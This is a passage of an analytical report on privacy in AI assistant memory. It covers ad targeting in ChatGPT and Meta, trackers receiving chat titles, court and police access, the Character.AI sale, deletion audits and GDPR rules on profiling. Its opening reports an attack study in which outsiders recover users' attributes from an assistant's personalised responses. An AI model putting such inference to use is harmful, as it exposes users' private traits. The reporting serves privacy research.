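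Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, their method scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier methods. On memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, it averaged 0.500, against 0.180 for the best alternative. That test used only 20 facts per service, all of which the researchers had confirmed the service had kept. The results therefore do not show how much of everything a user said could be recovered by an outsider.

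The text of the first response revealed almost nothing about the user. In a balanced subset of the benchmark cases, the score was 0.003 from that text and 0.651 after a series of interactions. Even after the full series, more than a third of the claims did not match the reference information, so an outsider could also form false beliefs about the user.

Hiding the memory store does not prevent these inferences, because a personalised choice has to depend on something about the user. Filtering individual responses left much of the information recoverable. Agents revealed less under stronger controls that took earlier interactions into account, but they also became worse at personalised tasks.

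## Who else obtains chat histories and profiles

Outsiders can sometimes get what a user told an assistant from the provider, without having to infer it from the assistant's behavior. Providers also use conversations for purposes the user did not have in mind. Recipients may get anything from a count of clicks on an advertisement to every message a person has typed.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

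OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, explains how the company selects ads. In its example, a user who asks for potluck ideas sees an ad for an enchilada kit. Advertisers submit ads in advance, each with its text, a landing page and hints about the conversations it suits. The ad system compares these with the subject and intent of the chat, and can also use the user's general location and language. If several ads fit, their relevance and the advertisers' bids determine which comes first.

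With ad personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, memories, and the user's reactions to earlier ads. It can use ChatGPT's personalised answers in the current chat, so a remembered detail that appears in an answer might then influence an ad. Users can turn off all personalisation, or only the use of past chats and memory, but the current chat still affects which ads they see. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

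Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI says that they never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses, and that it never sells user data to them. An advertiser that aims an ad at conversations about wedding budgets can still guess what a visitor who clicks on it was discussing, and it learns the visitor's name if they buy something. OpenAI says it will include guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make such guesses less certain.

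These assurances are about what leaves the company. OpenAI still analyses private conversations to earn money from ads, which is a commercial use even if no advertiser reads them. The proposed sixth parameter of contextual integrity, use, would cover this kind of case. The ad system also keeps a list of topics for each user, in effect a second profile. Users can delete this list, but the chats it is based on remain.

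OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. The rule applies to the chat where the ad would appear. If a user mentions high blood pressure in one chat and asks for a soup recipe in another, OpenAI's help page does not rule out an ad for low-salt stock beside the recipe. OpenAI also tries to keep ads away from minors, partly by inferring users' ages from the topics they discuss and the times they use ChatGPT.

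### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Users could avoid this only by not talking to the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

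Like OpenAI, Meta does its ad targeting internally, but it can combine the chats with years of information about the user's friends, clicks and interests. The resulting ads appear in apps where the user may not connect them with a conversation.

Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to show ads. OpenAI's rule instead limits where ads appear. Neither rule works well when a conversation only implies a trait, such as when a request for recipes without pork suggests the user's religion.

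### Trackers on chatbot pages

A tracker is code from an advertising or analytics company that a website includes in its pages. When a page loads, the code makes the user's browser contact that company, often sending the page's address and title with an identifier such as a cookie. On a news site, this reveals which article someone read. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) explains that chatbot sites are different because the address and title can contain a chat's identifier and a summary of the user's question, and because the user is often signed in.

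Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined what nine assistants send to such companies. Most of the researchers work at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid. They tested all nine in a browser and eight as Android apps, in Spain in May 2026, as Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* (2026). Every service contacted at least one advertising or analytics company, and 44 companies received data in total. Six web versions and three apps sent part of the conversation:

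| What the service sent | Which services |
|---|---|
| Link to the chat | Five web versions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
| Title of the chat | Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat |
| Screenshot and latest prompt | Grok, from pages that users had shared |
| Text the user typed | Perplexity's Android app |

Chat titles can reveal a lot because the assistant writes them to summarise the first question. Someone who asks what mortgage they can afford on their salary may get a title that mentions both. The data was usually sent with an identifier linked to the user's account, such as a hashed email address. Hashing turns the address into a string that is hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. A company that already has the address can therefore match the chat to its own records.

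In May, IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) reported that Grok and Perplexity had sent trackers conversation links with weak access control, so anyone with a link might be able to read the conversation. The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objected that the announcement was more dramatic than its evidence, because only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity carried this risk. For ChatGPT and Claude, a leaked link did not open the chat. The objection seems fair for those two products, and Oliveira's team stresses that it has no evidence that any recipient read conversations. But the study documents that trackers received the data, so users were relying on them not to misuse it.

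Providers decide which trackers to include, and users have limited means to stop them. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the third-party services remained active after users rejected cookies. Not all of these services received chat content, so the figure does not measure how many conversations leaked. Spain's data-protection authority has asked for an EU-level review.

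For *Tracking Conversations*, researchers typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, and three smaller services (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the full text of the conversation to Microsoft. Fifteen sent the chat's web address to a combined 29 destinations, according to PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*. Ordinary features can also disclose prompts. When one answer included a Google map, the page sent Google the user's exact words as the search query. The provider could have looked up the location on its own servers and sent only coordinates.

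*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 13 of 25 general-purpose chatbots sent chat titles to trackers, most often Google's and Meta's. Because both companies have trackers on so many chatbots, switching between assistants may not hide much from them. A series of titles linked to one identifier could also reveal much more about a person than any single title.

### Staff, courts and police

People who work for a provider can read some conversations. In 2025, Google told Gemini users in its privacy notice that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted their activity. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that a small team reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban the account and, if it saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm,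 contact the police.

This threshold became controversial after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June. Its staff had considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet the company's criteria. OpenAI later said it would report such an account under its revised rules. A lower threshold might prevent some attacks, but the police would also receive more private conversations from people who would never have hurt anyone.

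A court can order a company to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, normally within 30 days. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but it kept the data it had already set aside. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this order in January 2026.

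Parties in a lawsuit received those chats, under court restrictions, to determine whether ChatGPT reproduced news articles. The remaining text can still reveal personal attributes, as the tests on filtered ChatGPT histories showed.

In a US warrant that became public in October 2025, investigators asked OpenAI for information about whoever had entered certain prompts into ChatGPT. Police usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's records, but here they started with the prompts, which the suspected administrator of child-abuse websites had described to an undercover agent. OpenAI supplied data, although the investigators had by then identified the suspect from other things he told the agent. The case shows that police can use a distinctive prompt to find its author if the provider keeps a searchable log.

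### The sale of Character.AI

In all these cases the provider keeps control of the log, but a sale gives another company control of it. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot had told users who asked about privacy that it was "a safe, confidential space". The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it seemed to allow the sale of at least some chat histories.

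On 16 November the company signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which would serve as the opening bid in an auction. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the buyer had been formed a day before it bid. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes three terms that mattered to users:

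- The court would have to let chats and account data move without any further consent.
- Character.AI's statements to the buyer about privacy and user consent would expire when the sale closed.
- The court could not impose duties on the buyer that it had not accepted.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the chats. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, adds that the chats were linked to IP addresses and to risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users.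 The buyer would therefore also get some of the company's conclusions about people.

The court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to assess the sale. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office objected to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, then withdrew their objections after the bidder named its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Knowing who backs a buyer helps a court judge it but does not limit what the buyer may do.

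Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 will be transferred.

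This is a real concession to the attorneys general, although it could miss children who gave a false age. For adults, the company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards but lists no specific limits on how the buyer may use their chats. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, so the judge could add protections or refuse the sale.

### Raw text and inferred interests

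A recipient can learn more later from a user's text than from a conclusion drawn from it. ChatGPT's advertisers get totals and perhaps a guess about the people who click. An interest label such as "cooking" supports few further inferences, but it can be wrong, and a recipient can't check it without the original messages. Trackers mostly receive links and titles, but in the worst cases they receive the user's own words.

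Reviewers, litigants, police and the buyer of a company can receive full conversations. Anyone who holds them can analyze them again years later, using a better model or combining them with other records. Deleting the assistant's memory entries would not affect their copy. The cost is unlikely to deter them, since even in 2023 a model could profile a person for a few cents. The cash in the Character.AI bid is about $1.30 per US account not registered to a minor, and that price includes the app, the brand and the models.

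## What users expect and what they can control

Users can delete only information they know about and can access. Most of them never see what an assistant could infer from their chats, so researchers have shown people such inferences and recorded their reactions.

### Reactions to inferences about oneself

Monteiro and colleagues ran their inference tool on the chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users. For each person, the tool read up to 100 recent conversations, with at most four messages from each. It scored each inference for confidence and sensitivity, and participants could trace any inference back to the messages it was based on.

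The inferences covered identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive one they had not chosen. This gave 215 inferences, two per category for each participant, except that one person had only one about relationships.

On five-point scales, participants averaged 4.3 for feeling interested and 1.7 each for feeling upset and afraid. One compared the tool to a journal. Participants' average comfort with an inference was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

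People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Comfort averaged 3.2 for the 12 intrusive inferences that people expected and 1.7 for the 23 that they found surprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to a suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, close to the three-quarters in the earlier email test. Inaccurate inferences caused more of the discomfort than accurate ones did. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate inferences, such as one that treated a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, and with 15 accurate ones, including one about gender identity. They also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about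 family.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Recipient and use | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The provider, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

The survey paired each recipient with only one use, so the ratings don't show whether people trust OpenAI or just like better answers. Participants also didn't rate ChatGPT's advertising arrangement, which falls between the first two rows because OpenAI uses the conversation to choose ads and advertisers receive only totals.

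The participants were mostly young Americans who knew a lot about AI and had agreed to let a research tool process their chats. People with more to hide may be less likely to volunteer. The study gives good reasons why an inference can feel wrong, but a sample of 18 is too small to show how common each reaction is.

### Predicting what a model will infer

If people could foresee what a model would infer about them, they could leave out the details that support the inference. *Beyond PII* tested whether 240 US adults could foresee such inferences. Each read four short comments from SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit-style posts, and judged which of eight attributes a model could infer. When choosing the comments, the researchers preferred ones that revealed only one attribute.

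Participants spotted the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of them spotted the attribute in all four comments, compared with about 3% expected from guessing. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. Only 28% of their rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One participant changed a taxi driver's "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which left the clue in place. Another hid an MBA by writing "my degree".

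Rewording was the most common strategy and the least effective. In a sample of the rewrites, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers included extra successes in the sample.

Hiding personal attributes could be harder in real conversations, since nobody tells users which attribute to hide and clues build up over many messages. But people might try harder to protect their own secrets than a fictional person's.

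### Beliefs about memory

People also differ in what they think memory is. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, all in their late teens or twenties. Some thought memory ended with each chat. Others thought the company added their conversations to the model's training data. A third group, closer to the truth, described a process that summarises chats and saves selected points. Several said they did not know.

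These beliefs can lead people to choose the wrong setting. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat might start a new one to make the assistant forget an embarrassing topic. Someone who thinks memory and training are the same might opt out of training and expect the assistant to stop remembering. The sample is small, and some participants used older or different assistants, so some beliefs that were wrong about ChatGPT may have been accurate for the assistants they used.

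In the interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, some users of AI companions felt in control of what the companion thought of them, while another was sure that the provider kept its own copy. Both can be right, because a user can edit what an assistant uses without erasing what the company holds.

### What each setting removes

In an audit of 87 chatbot apps, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) identifies nine kinds of user control, including memory switches, unsaved chats and training opt-outs. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory settings on its main memory page and most of the other controls in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

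| Action in ChatGPT | What it removes or stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch memory off | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if the user switches it on again |
| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | Personalisation, and the remembered information in the summary | Past chats |
| Delete a saved memory | Its use in later personalisation | The original chat, and a log for up to 30 days |
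| Delete a chat | The chat, immediately from the account and normally within 30 days from OpenAI's systems | Separately saved memories and files, de-identified copies, and anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Use a temporary chat | New memories, a place in the chat history, and use in training | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Correct the summary | The mistaken statement | The messages that led to it |
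| Export data | Nothing | Everything, plus a new copy on the user's device |

In the older system, two similar-looking switches have different effects. Turning off "Reference saved memories" leaves the saved list intact, according to OpenAI, while turning off "Reference chat history" schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. In either system, ChatGPT may still use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off.

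ChatGPT's temporary chats are less separate from memory than in 2024, when they did not use it at all. Users now choose before the first message whether a temporary chat can read existing memories. If they later save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can draw on, even if it started without personalisation. Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it, though Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default. With both products, users have to choose the mode before disclosing anything.

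Opting out of training is a separate control. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it covers new conversations, deletes nothing and does not change memory. Few people would expect that rating an answer with a thumbs up or down may let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even after the user has opted out.

Users can export their chat history and read the messages a system may draw inferences from, but those messages don't show what it inferred. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires 24 hours after that. The file contains the chat history and "other relevant account data". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports no specific memory field in exports from Claude or Gemini, although Claude users can export memory separately.

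### Whether deletion works

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested whether five assistants behaved as their documentation describes, using free accounts in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes, and worked these into ordinary chats. They chose unusual values to make lucky guesses less likely. Then they deleted all the chats and memories they could, waited 48 hours and asked the assistants about each attribute by name.

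ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers, Copilot in 23.8% and the companion app Replika in 13.4%. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini in none. ChatGPT's answers included a bowel disease and a visa approval, which would be hard to guess.

The 48-hour wait limits what this test proves. OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete chats and warns that memory updates take time, so the assistant may have been using data already scheduled for deletion. The results also varied oddly. In a second set of accounts, where the details came from pasted text, Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9%, while Gemini's was 7.9%. Because the test used only two invented people, one incomplete deletion could change a rate considerably. The results are still relevant to someone who lends out a laptop two days after clearing an account.

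### Inferences that no list contains

Jarin and colleagues also compared what users can see with what an assistant can reveal to them, after deleting the chats but keeping the memory. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed.

| Assistant | Visible memory | "What do you remember about me?" | A question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
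| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than visible memory did. Much of that gap comes from Copilot and Gemini, which displayed no entries in this test. Among the other three assistants, the gap averaged 14 points, and Claude had none. Asking an assistant what it remembers is a poor check. In reply to that general question, Claude mentioned only 6% of the attributes, though its memory page displayed 25%.

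Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to stored data that users cannot see. Some of it could instead come from inference, since a model that has a date of birth can work out an age when asked. Users cannot tell these apart, and the two need different remedies. A provider could display a hidden entry, but an inference made during an answer may never be stored.

In the sick-leave example, a memory page might show that Alice asked for help with a note to her manager. If the assistant later guesses that she has a chronic illness and suggests a less demanding job, the guess may exist only in the processing that produced the suggestion. ChatGPT's list of sources might link to the old chat but would not show the guess.

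Monteiro and colleagues' tool fills part of this gap by generating inferences for people to inspect. These are inferences a model could make, and they may differ from the ones ChatGPT has made. To display every inference, a provider would first have to record them all, which would create a more revealing profile of each user than the one that exists now.

### Editing a profile or setting a rule

In help text reproduced by Dash and colleagues, OpenAI tells users "You're in control" because they can review and delete saved memories. This is partly right, since wrong inferences caused much of the discomfort in Monteiro and colleagues' study, and people are well placed to correct mistakes about themselves. One participant wanted to reply to an inference, "I only asked you one time." Links to source messages helped participants distinguish remarks taken out of context from things the model had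 made up.

Monteiro and colleagues propose extending this control to inferences. Users could accept or reject each new inference, later correct it or set an expiry date, and approve any transfer to outsiders. They acknowledge that constant approval requests could burden users.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, argue that this leaves too much work to individuals. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some had not thought about storage when they wrote the message, and others had been distressed, sleep-deprived or drunk. People struggled to find the right conversation, and some still doubted that the information was "truly gone" after they deleted it. Because the researchers recruited only people with such an experience, the study does not measure how common these problems are.

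Reviewing saved entries takes users less time than cleaning up the conversations those entries came from. In Dash and colleagues' audit, the 65 people with entries had about 32 each, which takes minutes to read. Volunteers from four countries who donated their complete ChatGPT histories had sent more than a thousand messages each on average, and a fact they wanted to remove could be in any of them.

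Users' lack of foresight about what will be stored is harder to overcome. In Jarin and colleagues' test, when pasted text contained phrases such as "remember this", the share of attributes stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Someone who pastes in an old email to get a summary is unlikely to check it for such phrases.

Xu and colleagues propose standing rules instead. Their prototype, FENCE, protects 15 categories of information unless the user changes them, including health, finance, negative self-image and emotionally vulnerable disclosures. A small model checks each message, and if one matches a protected category, the software keeps the entire conversation out of memory. The assistant can still use the information within that conversation, which the software deletes after 24 hours by default.

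Fifteen people who had previously wanted an assistant to forget something tried the same task with FENCE and with ordinary memory controls. They found FENCE easier to use and understand, and more trustworthy. Each session lasted about an hour, so the test provides little evidence about months of use. FENCE does not address provider-side risks such as training, staff access and breaches.

Rules based on categories can also remove too much. If someone mentions a breakup while planning a holiday, FENCE keeps their hotel preferences out of memory too, unless they relax the protection. Monteiro and colleagues found that people were least comfortable sharing inferences about their relationships and most comfortable sharing inferences about their interests, but reactions within each category varied too much to justify a ban. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who is happy for an assistant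 to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

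## What the GDPR requires of profiles built from conversations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It contains no rules written for AI memory, but its general rules cover every step a company takes to turn conversations into a profile. Suppose a user asks an assistant for low-sugar recipes on several evenings. The assistant saves "wants low-sugar recipes", and a background process later adds "probably has diabetes". The provider now holds the user's messages, an entry that restates them, and an inference the user never stated.

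The inference may well be wrong. If 7% of users have diabetes, 60% of them ask for low-sugar recipes at some point, and 10% of everyone else does too, the share of those who ask that has diabetes is

(0.07 × 0.60) / (0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.10) ≈ 0.31

More than two-thirds of the people with this entry would not have the disease. Some might be losing weight, and others might be cooking for a diabetic parent.

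### Personal data and profiling

Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on how to interpret the regulation, explained "relating to" in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a case under the GDPR's predecessor. A trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script, and the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Information, including opinions and assessments, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A profile entry such as "probably has diabetes" is an assessment of the user, so it is personal data even if it is false.

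An earlier judgment, *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, though the facts about the applicant in it were. This exception is unlikely to help a provider, because an inference about someone's health describes the person rather than how the law applies to them.

Under the *Nowak* test, the GDPR covers every entry in the audit of ChatGPT's memory, not just the 28% that GPT-4o labelled as containing personal data. Even a preference for short replies relates to an identifiable user once the provider stores it in that user's account and uses it to change the replies they receive.

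The GDPR can still apply to a chat log after the account name is removed. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the Court held that data without names can be personal data for an organisation that can link them to people, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. Chat logs are difficult to classify because the text itself may identify the writer.

Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, economic situation, preferences or behaviour. Guessing that a user has diabetes clearly qualifies. Saving a stated preference may not, since it involves little evaluation, but using it to predict what else the user will want probably does. The GDPR does not ban profiling but attaches duties to it, some of which depend on what the provider does with the result.

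### Who has to comply

The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a personal account, this is normally the company that runs the assistant. When an employer buys the assistant for its staff, the employer is usually the controller for its own purposes, and the provider processes data on its behalf.

Automation does not change who is responsible. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), uses a business trip as an example. A company might have an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent read an employee's calendar and book the tickets. The analysis of purpose, legal basis and necessary data is the same in each case.

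The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so a user who tells an assistant about a parent's diabetes is normally exempt. According to Recital 18, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities.

### A legal basis for remembering

Article 6(1) lists the only six legal bases for processing personal data. Three are realistic for a commercial assistant: the processing is necessary for a contract with the user, the user has consented, or the company has a legitimate interest that the user's interests and rights do not override.

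In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose. Personalised content on a social network did not appear to meet this test, because the company could offer an equivalent service without it. A provider whose assistant works with memory switched off has the same difficulty relying on a contract as its legal basis, even though the user signed up for a personal assistant. The provider has a better argument if the user wrote "remember that I want low-sugar recipes", because remembering that preference is then the service the user asked for. That argument does not extend to inferring that the user has diabetes, which the assistant does not need to know to suggest recipes.

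Legitimate interests are a more flexible legal basis. Under the usual test, as the AEPD sets it out, the company must identify its interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the person's rights. Saving a user's preference for short answers could easily pass. The test becomes harder to pass as inferences become more intimate and less expected. In the Meta case, the Court found that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without consent.

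Consent gives the user the most say, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A switch that is on by default does not meet this standard.

Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp €1.82 million on 1 June 2026. Elkjøp had used customer data for marketing, profiling and personalisation without a sufficient legal basis, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 3193*. The violations affected more than six million loyalty club members, according to PPC Land's *Elkjop hit with NOK 20m GDPR fine over loyalty club consent failures*. In 2025 Italy's authority also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for its data processing.

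### When a recipe request becomes health data

Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data unless one of its exemptions applies. Special categories cover data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. They also cover data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. A provider needs an Article 9 exemption in addition to a legal basis under Article 6.

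A profile entry such as "probably has diabetes" is a statement about someone's health, so Article 9 applies to it. In the Meta case, the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information.

The entry "wants low-sugar recipes" is much harder to classify. Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough that someone could draw an inference, or whether someone must actually draw it or intend to. The Court has moved steadily towards the broader reading.

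*Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, 2022, case C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. Because a name can show that someone has a partner of the same sex, the Court held that publishing it counted as processing special-category data, even though the declaration never mentioned sexual orientation. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *EU court* that it was enough that a reader could work out the sensitive fact by comparison or deduction.

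*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) is closer to the recipe example. A German pharmacy sold medicines through Amazon, including some that didn't require a prescription. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, argued that an order for non-prescription medicine supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the buyer's health. The buyer might be ill, stocking a medicine cabinet or shopping for a relative. The Court disagreed and classified the order details as health data, even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the customer.

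The main argument for the broad reading is that a person can suffer the same harm whatever the company intended. Under a narrower reading, a company could store revealing data and avoid Article 9 by never recording what the data implies. Anyone who obtained the data could still infer it with one inexpensive request to a modern language model.

The strongest argument against applying Article 9 to any data that could reveal sensitive traits is that it would cover too much. If language models can infer something about health or religion from almost any long conversation, then almost every long conversation contains special-category data. Article 9 was meant to give extra protection to a limited set of data. If it applies this widely, companies may respond with consent requests that people accept without reading, and the extra protection would mean little.

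The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, advises in its guidelines on social media targeting that a single record of a visit to a place associated with a religion is generally not special-category data by itself. It can become so if the company combines it with other data or uses it to draw conclusions about religion. The guidelines predate the three judgments, but the Meta judgment also allows for context, because it required the German court to check whether the data actually allowed someone to learn sensitive facts.

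The judgments make it hard to argue that a company must intend to make the inference. They are less clear about how strong the evidence has to be. One request for a low-sugar cake is weaker evidence of illness than an order for medicine, and a national court could reasonably treat it as an ordinary preference. A profile that also contains questions about blood glucose and foot pain would be stronger evidence of illness, even if each entry seemed harmless. A cautious provider would therefore judge the whole profile rather than each line.

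In the Meta case, the Court also considered data that a company collects as a block and cannot separate into sensitive and non-sensitive items. If the block contains at least one sensitive item and no exemption applies, the prohibition covers the whole block. A provider that copies a user's entire chat history into a background process would therefore need either a way to separate the sensitive parts or an exemption that covers the whole history.

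Explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a), is the most realistic exemption. Another covers information that people have manifestly made public, but a message typed into a private chat is not public. A user who asks for a diabetic menu arguably consents to the use of that information in the answer, but the request is much harder to interpret as explicit consent to a lasting record. Anthropic's option to let Claude store health topics comes closer because the user makes a separate choice about sensitive information. The validity of that consent would still depend on what the user learns before choosing.

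A user cannot consent for someone else. If the low-sugar recipes are for the user's mother, a profile entry that mentions her diabetes is her health data, and she may never have used the assistant. None of the exemptions clearly applies.

### The Xandr fine

Norway's data-protection authority recently applied the broad reading to advertising. On 2 October 2026, it fined Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner. The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* explains that Xandr had processed data about users of Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. The decision itself gives the fine as about €8.5 million, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*.

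The data passed through real-time bidding, an automated auction for each advertising space. Xandr received at least a person's advertising ID, their IP address and the fact that they were using Grindr. The authority held that this last fact was itself data concerning sexual orientation, so Xandr needed explicit consent. Xandr relied on consent that Grindr had collected, but that consent was invalid. The authority decided that companies sharing responsibility for data must each check that the consent is valid and covers their own processing.

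The authority's published findings are about bidding data, although some descriptions of the case make it sound like a ruling on advertising profiles. The privacy group noyb, which brought the complaint with the Norwegian Consumer Council, concludes in *Privacy win* (2026) that profiling people's interests, habits, location and behaviour requires valid consent. The authority's findings do not depend on Xandr having labelled anyone as gay. A fact about which service someone used was enough without any recorded inference, which makes the case more relevant to chat logs in one respect.

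The decision covers July 2018 to April 2020. The complaint dates from January 2020, so enforcement took almost seven years. According to Rijo, Xandr deleted records about its processing when it knew the authority was investigating. The maximum fine was €20 million because the authority based it on Xandr's turnover rather than Microsoft's. Xandr could appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board.

Advertising companies that receive chat titles from trackers face a similar problem. A title such as "Low-sugar meals for type 2 diabetes", sent with an identifier, reveals more about health than most app names reveal about sexuality. If other authorities follow Norway's reasoning, these companies could not rely on the chatbot's cookie banner without checking it.

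### Purpose, minimisation and accuracy

The principles in Article 5 apply to all personal data, even when there is a valid legal basis for using it, and three of them limit what an assistant should remember.

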